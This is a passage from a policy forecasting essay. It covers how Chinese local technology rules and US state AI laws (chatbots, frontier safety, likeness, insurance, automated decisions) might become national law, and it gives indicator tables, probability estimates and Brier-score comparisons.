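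Luo and colleagues found that the central government took an average of 5.7 years to become involved with a local policy, while Wang and Yang put the typical wait for promising local innovations at a year or two. Part of the gap may arise because Luo and colleagues date a policy from the first appearance of its name in any document since 1980.

Luo and colleagues followed leaders who moved between cities and found that differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between cities did. After the leader who launched a policy left, its spread to other cities slowed by 41.6% and never recovered. The slowdown was greater when the leader left without a promotion. Lu, an economist, studied provincial leaders whom the central government moved and found that they tend to repeat some of their earlier policies in the new province, so two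 provinces with the same rule may have had the same governor.

Chinese cities copied less from each other when their leaders had similar backgrounds and so competed for the same promotions. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of Beijing, which chose a lottery for car licence plates instead of copying Shanghai's auctions. Zhu, in *Intergovernmental Relations and Innovation Diffusion of Policy Pilots across Chinese Local Governments*, argues that a city may adopt a rival's goal but avoid its method, for fear of looking like a follower. A count of cities using the same method would miss such a city.

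Promotion incentives for local leaders changed in about 2013. Before then, a leader who scored one standard deviation higher on policy innovation was 8.2% more likely to be promoted. Afterwards, innovation made no detectable difference, and prompt compliance with central policies raised the chance of promotion by 7.8%. Local policies continued to spread to about five cities in their first three years, while the number of cities reached by central policies nearly tripled from about ten.

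In Wang and Yang's data, the number of new central experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020, but the share that went national stayed stable. A pilot today may be no less likely to go national than one from 2005, but there are fewer pilots, and a city acting alone has less to gain.

### Six technology rules

| Rule | First local version | The centre's part | National rule | Result |
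|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon trading | Seven pilots, authorised in 2011 | Chose the sites | National market, 2021 | Scaled up |
| Personal credit scores | Suining county, 2010 | National plan in 2014, then more than 40 trial cities | None | Left local |
| Data protection | Shenzhen, June 2021 | Told Shenzhen in 2020 to explore data property rights | Two national laws, 2021 | Written in parallel |
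| Ride-hailing licences | Shanghai, 2015 | Was drafting its own rules | Measures by seven agencies, 2016 | Scaled up as a floor |
| An alternative to face scans | Hangzhou, drafted in 2020 | None | Measures of 2025 | Scaled up |
| Driverless cars | Shenzhen, 2022 | National pilot from 2023 | Draft chapter, 2026 | Pending |

Carbon trading comes closest to the textbook pilot. The planning agency authorised it in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, and extended it nationwide after a single wave of pilots. Companies had to surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and the national market kept that requirement. The date was much harder to predict than the outcome. In 2015 Xi announced a national market for 2017, but trading began only in July 2021, and at first only among power companies. The central government had moved the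 project to a different ministry in 2018, which probably added to the delay.

Social credit shows that a local rule may not enter national law even when the central government backs the wider system with a plan and many trial sites. Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, began grading residents in 2010. The State Council published a plan for a nationwide social credit system in 2014, and the central government then named dozens of trial cities, some of which gave residents a score. But the plan did not call for personal scores, and in late 2020 the State Council's office told local governments to stop penalising people without a legal basis. The draft national law that the planning agency published in 2022 did not include personal scores either.

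Shenzhen's data regulation was mostly not a forerunner of national law. The city passed it on 29 June 2021, when the National People's Congress had already passed the Data Security Law and was considering the Personal Information Protection Law. Shenzhen's attempt to define property rights in data, which the central government had asked it to explore, was more original. Five years later, the central government is still working on that question. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data property rights among the subjects on which the cabinet wants faster legislation.

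Shanghai licensed the ride-hailing company Didi in October 2015, and the transport ministry published draft national rules within days. Shanghai's experience can hardly have shaped the draft in that time, so the ministry and the city were probably coordinating. The final measures of 2016 required every platform to hold a licence but let cities add conditions. Beijing and Shanghai promptly limited the work to drivers with local household registration.

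Face recognition is the only case here where a city acted without a central request. After a law professor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for requiring face scans, the city drafted a rule in 2020 to stop property managers from forcing them on residents. In 2021, before Hangzhou's rule took effect, the Supreme People's Court told judges nationwide to apply a similar principle. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry then issued national measures, in force since June 2025, that bar organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would work. The central agencies may have been reacting to the same lawsuit as the city was.

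### Local AI rules, and AI rules that started in Beijing

Between 2019 and 2021 the science ministry approved 18 national pilot zones for AI, nearly all of them cities. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) surveys the local AI programmes of 2017 and 2018 and describes them as trials within a top-down policy, meant to spread to other regions if they succeed. Most of these programmes offer money, talent schemes and test facilities, so they contain few rules that the central government could adopt.

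China's two best-known local AI laws, passed by Shenzhen and Shanghai in 2022, mainly promote the industry. Shenzhen lets companies try out low-risk AI products that no Chinese standard covers yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. Shanghai plans a list of high-risk products that need a compliance review. That review is the only burdensome requirement in either law, so a forecaster asking whether "the Shanghai model" will become national law should ask about the review specifically.

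Rules on driverless vehicles have gone further. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation made the driver, or the owner or manager if there was no driver, liable for an accident that was the vehicle's fault, with a right to recover the money from the manufacturer. The industry ministry and three other central bodies launched a national pilot in 2023, and Beijing and Wuhan followed with their own regulations in 2025. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the plan calls for legislation on "intelligent driving". In August 2026 the Standing Committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

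China's most important AI rules were not tried locally first. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued national rules on recommendation algorithms (in force from March 2022), "deep synthesis" or synthetic media (January 2023), and generative AI (August 2023). They published the draft generative AI rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release. A count of cities that had already adopted such rules would have been zero in each case, as with the EU's AI Act.

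A rule's subject may explain whether cities or the central government act first. The algorithm rules require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to assess their risks and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, which had approved thousands of filings by October 2025, according to the privacy association IAPP. The Communist Party is unlikely to let cities experiment with control of public opinion, and an online service reaches the whole country as soon as it launches. Cities can test rules for cars, power plants and apartment gates because these operate locally. If this explanation is right, the central government will also act first on AI companions. Chambers reports that the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules in December 2025 for services that simulate human personalities and interact emotionally with users.

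### Where a national AI law stands

China still has no comprehensive AI law, and Chambers says legislative work has moved away from a single statute. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but it mostly directs the state to support innovation and strengthen oversight. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies.

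The single statute returned to the agenda in 2026. MLex reported in May that the State Council's plan for the year included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. On 3 November an official of the planning agency promised to speed up work on a "foundational" and comprehensive law that would draw on China's experience governing AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). No official draft has appeared.

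The wording of the plans helps predict which bills will advance. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* reports that the head of the legislature promised to "step up research" on AI legislation but to "revise" the Road Traffic Safety Law. The road bill reached the Standing Committee that August, but the AI bill did not.

A first reading is the event to watch, much as a Commission proposal is in the EU. The same August session gave a first reading to a law against cross-border corruption, which the Standing Committee passed ten weeks later, on 6 November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list the road-safety revision among the laws adopted that day, so a first reading doesn't guarantee quick passage. The chance of an AI law by the end of 2027 is probably low while there is no draft, but it should rise steeply if a draft reaches the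 Standing Committee.

### Four indicators that fit China

Most of the eight American indicators have no clear use in China, because party control and lobbying for preemption play no comparable role there. Four other indicators fit the Chinese system better.

| Indicator | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central ministry sponsors the trial | About 54% of sponsored trials go national, against 14% to 26% of all local policies | The two studies count different things | Fairly strong |
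| A national plan names the rule | Trials with a timetable: 62%, without: 36% | Social credit had a plan and no national score | Moderate for a dated commitment, weak for a mention |
| Several places test it | Carbon trading had seven sites | Agricultural disaster insurance ran in 14 provinces, county budget reform in 1,246 counties, and neither went national | Weak |
| The responsible officials are rising | Stronger career incentives at a site add 7 points; a policy's spread slows when its author leaves | Innovation stopped helping promotion after 2013 | Moderate until 2013, uncertain since |

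A ministry sponsor is the most useful of the four signs for technology rules, although Hangzhou's face-scan rule went national without one. Sponsored trials go national more often partly because ministries choose ideas they already like, but that doesn't matter to a forecaster who can see which ideas they chose. The number of sites could mislead, because a ministry that keeps adding waves of trials may be undecided. The wealth of the sites is probably a better sign. Wang and Yang found that trials in richer places went national more often, especially when the central government had set no timetable, though they call this evidence suggestive.

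Driverless-car rules score well on the first three indicators and badly on the fourth. The minister in office when the national pilot began left in 2025, and lawmakers removed the successor, Li Lecheng, on 6 November 2026. Luo and colleagues found that a central policy gained 22.9% fewer adopters after the minister who started it left. But that figure measures how cities respond to a ministry's policy. The driverless rules are now in a bill before the national legislature, where a change of minister should matter less.

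## US state AI rules: what the indicators say now

In China, a forecaster can check whether a ministry backs a local rule, but no federal agency backs the American state AI laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop many of these laws.

### What the states have passed

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 in 2026 by 1 July. MultiState counted 144 for 2025, so trends are only reliable within one tracker. By Brennen's count, states had enacted 10% fewer laws than at the same point in 2025, and 26% fewer states had enacted any (29 against 39). Ten of the states without a new law, including California, were still in session, so the gap has probably narrowed.

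Party control explains little about which states have passed AI laws. By July, 61% of Republican-run states and 69% of Democratic-run states had passed one. About 31% of the laws had sponsors from both parties, almost the same share as in 2025.

The parties' choice of subjects changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 only California and New York, both Democratic-run, passed laws on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. In 2026 six Democratic-run and eight Republican-run states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar laws. Only Democratic-run states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

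Washington may have influenced these choices. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 listed kinds of state law that the federal government should leave alone, including laws on child safety and data centres, and states were active on both subjects in 2026. Brennen thinks the subjects would have attracted attention anyway, which is plausible because California and New York acted before the order. Still, the number of chatbot laws now partly reflects which state laws the White House was willing to tolerate.

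### From blocking state laws to replacing them

| Date | Federal proposal | Duty on AI companies | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | None | Blocked, had it passed |
| December 2025 | Executive order | None | Lawsuits and a threat to broadband grants |
| March 2026 | White House framework | A light national standard | Blocked where they burden AI development |
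| June 2026 | House draft | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Laws on model development blocked for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | The same, plus government emergency orders | New duties on catastrophic risk blocked |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Overridden |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | None |

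The budget bill was a good vehicle for the moratorium because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

The December order created a task force to sue states whose AI laws were not "minimally burdensome" and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money. An order alone can't cancel a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

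According to Biometric Update, the White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers. Later bills have mostly kept this division.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that combined federal duties with preemption of state laws. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft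 turned a state minimum into a federal maximum. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project made the same objection in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors then collected comments for seven weeks and narrowed the preemption clause, according to Capitol Releases. They introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the 11 would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on advanced developers, so it was probably the FRONTIER Act.

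Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

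The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Unlike the repairers who signed the 2014 agreement with carmakers, advocates of AI regulation have not promised to stop seeking legislation in return.

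The sequence resembles the one on food labels, where companies got a federal block on state laws only alongside a mandatory federal rule. A federal block on state AI laws that comes without duties for companies now looks very unlikely, with a reasonable estimate under 3% by 3 January 2029, when the next Congress ends.

### What the November election changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). With 54 senators, they need six Republicans to end debate on a contested bill. Their control over which bills get hearings and votes matters more, because leaders' refusal to schedule votes stopped the federal bills on net neutrality, online sales tax and, for years, genetic discrimination.

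Democrats can pass much of what they want through the House alone, but President Trump keeps the veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. To override a veto, they would need the votes of about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives.

Pending bills expire on 3 January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced with new sponsor signatures and a new number. Trahan will then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who wants to "rein in Big Tech", is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

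Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's AI Act, will also join the US House. Wiener wants Congress to act within 100 days, and his proposals go far beyond SB 53. They include blocking self-improving AI systems until strong safeguards exist and capping the computing power that companies use for research and training, according to Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. Two first-term members out of 435 can't set the agenda, but they will be inside Congress, while past champions of state laws usually had to lobby from outside.

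If Congress responds to a new majority as the states in DellaVigna and Kim's data did, the election should help the rules on frontier developers and automated decisions more than chatbot rules, which both parties have adopted.

### Five groups of rules against eight indicators

The scores use the same tests as the sixteen past cases, and a question mark again means that a score is doubtful.

| State rules | 1 Breadth | 2 Both parties | 3 Conflict | 4 Industry | 5 Champion | 6 Narrow harm | 7 Carrier | 8 Deadline | Chance from the indicators |
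|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots and minors | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No? | Yes? | Yes | No? | 6% |
| Frontier safety plans and incident reports | No | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes | 4% |
| AI in health insurance decisions | No | Yes | No? | No | No? | No? | Yes | No? | 1.5% |
| High-risk automated decisions | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes? | No | 1.5% |
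| Voice and likeness copying | No | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | No? | No | 0.6% |

The last column uses only the four indicators that were noticeably more common among the enacted rules than the others: breadth, industry demand, narrow harm and federal carrier. It starts from the illustrative 3% base rate, or odds of 0.031. For frontier rules, industry demand multiplies the odds by 1.67 (5 of the 8 enacted rules had it, against 3 of the 8 others) and a federal carrier by 1.75. The lack of breadth multiplies them by 0.67 and the lack of narrow harm by 0.71. The four factors multiply to 1.39, giving odds of 0.043, or about 4%.

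The column is better for ranking the groups than for estimating their chances. One doubtful score can change a figure substantially, as with voice and likeness rules, which would rise from 0.6% to 4% if they had a carrier. The figures also start from a rate for all state rules, most of which never get a serious federal bill, whereas leaders of both parties were negotiating over the first two groups this year.

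Multiplying the chances of the remaining steps makes more sense for the two leading groups, and 535.fyi does the same for single bills. The inputs below are judgements, and another forecaster could defend quite different ones. Each forecast is the probability that a binding federal rule with the same target and main duty will exist by 3 January 2029.

### Companion chatbots and minors: 35% to 50%

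Most of the new state chatbot laws build on the 2025 laws of California and New York. Operators must warn users that the chatbot is not human and must deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican-supported bills tend to have stricter rules on age checks and parental supervision than Democratic-supported ones.

State chatbot rules have two kinds of counterpart in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to keep AI companions away from minors. Wider children's online safety legislation could also carry chatbot rules. Both chambers have passed versions of that legislation, though not in the same Congress, and in November some senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, as Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

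Suppose there is a 65% chance that both chambers agree on a children's online safety law, a 70% chance that it includes the states' main chatbot duties, and a 95% chance that the president signs it. The chance that those duties become federal law is then 43%. The 70% figure allows for a federal law that ignores chatbots, or one that bans minors from using companion chatbots instead of requiring warnings and safeguards as the states do.

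The 65% may be too high. The House and Senate still disagree about the duty of care, and children's bills have failed in earlier Congresses. However, the June compromise in the House removed preemption, the obstacle that has stopped many other bills.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, is much more likely than a ceiling. The House agreed to let states be stricter, the executive order exempted child-safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act leaves laws protecting minors in place. Republican-run states now have chatbot laws to defend, so a ceiling would hurt members of both parties politically at home.

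### Frontier safety plans and incident reports: 30% to 50%

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

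These differences create little conflict, because a company that reports within 72 hours everywhere meets both deadlines. The industry is probably more worried about the next law, as carmakers were in 1967, when only California had final exhaust standards. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the FRONTIER Act, saying that America needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks.

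The state laws are also moderate, which makes them easier to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. For example, California's governor vetoed Wiener's more demanding SB 1047 in 2024 and signed his SB 53 a year later. Callander and Harstad's model predicts that moderate versions win when states compete to supply the national policy.

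The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than the state laws in some ways. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it works in tiers:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks and report critical incidents.
2. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety plan and undergo an annual audit.
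3. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to assess their safeguards continuously.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A federal law like this would clearly count as scaling up. Unlike most past laws that companies sought in a hurry, it would not weaken the state rule.

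The estimates for each step are again rough. A 60% chance that both chambers pass the same text, a 70% chance that Trump signs it and a 95% chance that it keeps the states' main duties multiply to 40%. Forecasters will disagree most about the first figure. Industry made the same demand for a federal law on consumer privacy, and a bill cleared committee by an even stronger vote of 53 to 2, but there was still no federal law eight years after California's. AI differs in that Senate Republican leaders were themselves drafting a frontier bill, and the three state laws give people few rights that a federal bill would take away.

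A federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, is perhaps three times as likely as a floor, which allows them. Four of the five past laws that industry wanted were ceilings, and both the House and Senate texts would preempt state law. The FRONTIER Act would forbid "new substantive obligations" on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court could read "new" as leaving existing duties in place. States could still regulate how people use AI.

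Wiener opposes broad preemption, and the incoming majority could narrow the clause further. His campaign also shows why Indicators 4 and 5 are not independent evidence, since part of the industry helped to elect the champion. Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, spent more than $3 million supporting him, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

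The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, too soon for Congress to respond. Illinois's audit duty starts a year later, so if a federal bill is close to passage in late 2027, Congress could aim to pass it before that date. The chance of a national law by the end of 2027 is perhaps 20% to 30%.

### Voice and likeness copying: 8% to 20%

Tennessee passed its ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect people's voices from AI copies, and California and Illinois passed laws on digital replicas the same year. A similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Senators from both parties sponsored it in 2024 and again in 2025, when record companies, the actors' union and some large technology companies endorsed it.

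This group ranks last on the indicators, but the range above is higher than that ranking suggests because the bill already has a possible route to passage. In June the White House offered to support the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification if Congress preempted state AI laws (Stan 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). But an incoming Democratic majority has less reason to accept this trade, and free-speech groups object to it.

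The DEFIANCE Act, which would allow lawsuits over AI-made sexual images, covers a much narrower harm. The Senate passed it for a second time in January 2026, and Steptoe's (2026) tracker still listed it at that stage in June. If a bill this narrow can go two years without a House vote, a general right over one's voice and appearance will probably take longer.

A federal law that blocks some stricter state rules is more likely than one that sets a minimum states can exceed. The 2025 version of the bill would override state claims over digital replicas in general, but not state laws that existed before 2025 or laws on sexual or election deepfakes.

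### AI in health insurance decisions: 5% to 12%

States including Republican-run Iowa and Democratic-run Washington passed at least six laws in the first half of 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI. California's 2024 law, which many advocates treat as a model, requires that a qualified clinician, not software, make the final decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

Part of the rule is already federal. Since 2024, private insurers in the Medicare programme for older people have had to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, and the agency in charge has told them that a software prediction can't replace that judgement. The forecast is therefore about whether ordinary private insurers will face an equivalent federal duty.

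Limits on state power make the rule more likely to become national law. Federal law stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Advocates who win in Iowa therefore protect only some of the state's patients and still need Congress. Campaigners against sexual deepfakes also needed Congress when Section 230 limited what states could require of platforms.

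The estimate is lower because insurers are well organised and state laws of this kind cost them too little to make them want a federal one. But Congress regularly passes health bills, many of them written by Pallone's committee, so a single clause could get through without much notice. It would probably set a minimum standard, because federal insurance law usually lets states protect patients more.

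### High-risk automated decisions: 1% to 4%

Colorado's 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The state replaced it with a much narrower law in May 2026, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such broad protection in the states. The closest federal bill is the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to test these systems for discrimination.

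Rutinel champions Colorado's rule and may get a seat on Pallone's committee. Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer whom Bracy quotes, expects new momentum for federal rules on automated decisions, drawing on Colorado's among others. But Trump's executive order criticized Colorado's law by name, so he would almost certainly veto a federal version, and there is no sign of a two-thirds majority to override him. A narrower rule, for example on AI in hiring, would have a better chance but might not match Colorado's main duty. If the full rule did pass, its Democratic authors would want it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

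### How these compare with other forecasts

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) is far more optimistic about frontier AI. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption, to pass in the first few months of 2027. Hashim argues that Democrats need only a few Republican votes in the Senate, that Republicans now fear Trump less, and that AI companies will soften their opposition.

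All three points are reasonable, but the timetable is faster than in most past cases. The genetic discrimination bill had almost no open opponents when a new House majority took over in January 2007, and it became law 16 months later. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel 2026) also reports that members were more willing to regulate, but it identifies no quick path. A 10% chance of a signed frontier law by the end of June 2027 seems about right.

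Betting market prices need correcting before they are compared with these ranges. At the slope Le found for political contracts on Kalshi more than a month before closing, a price of 44 cents implies a chance of about 40%, and 22 cents implies about 10%. A price of 22 cents on a federal insurance rule would therefore match the estimate here, although it looks twice as high.

### What would show the ranking wrong

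The defence bill should provide the first evidence within weeks. If it includes the states' chatbot duties, the top forecast will have come true early. If negotiators drop all the online safety measures, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast, because they dropped the TAKE IT DOWN Act from a year-end package five months before it became law.

Several other events before the end of 2027 would count against these estimates:

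- No committee in either chamber approves a frontier bill by August 2027. The 30% to 50% range would then be too high, and 15% would be nearer.
- Technology companies stop asking for a frontier law once they comply with New York's and Illinois's. Their demand would then have depended on the deadline more than on fear of future state laws.
- Congress passes a frontier law as a floor. Industry demand would then be a poorer guide to the type of law than the past cases suggest.
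- Chatbot laws reach 30 states while the federal bills lose sponsors. That would be the pressure valve at work, and the group should fall below frontier rules.
- Either chamber passes a broad bill on automated decisions with more than a handful of Republican votes. The bottom forecast would then be badly wrong.

A Republican-run state passing a frontier law would raise that group's chance, since it now has no bipartisan adoption at all.

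The final outcomes can be scored against a forecaster who says 3% for every group. Taking 43%, 40%, 14%, 8% and 2% as the point forecasts for chatbots, frontier rules, voice copying, health insurance and automated decisions gives these Brier scores:

| What Congress enacts by 3 January 2029 | These forecasts | 3% for every group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Chatbot rules only | 0.102 | 0.189 |
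| Frontier rules only | 0.114 | 0.189 |
| Chatbot and frontier rules | 0.142 | 0.377 |
| Automated-decision rules only | 0.266 | 0.189 |

The forecasts will beat the baseline if either of the two leading groups becomes law, and will do worse than the baseline if Congress enacts nothing. The forecasts imply at least a one-in-three chance that neither group becomes law, because a deadlock over one bill would probably hurt the other's chances too.
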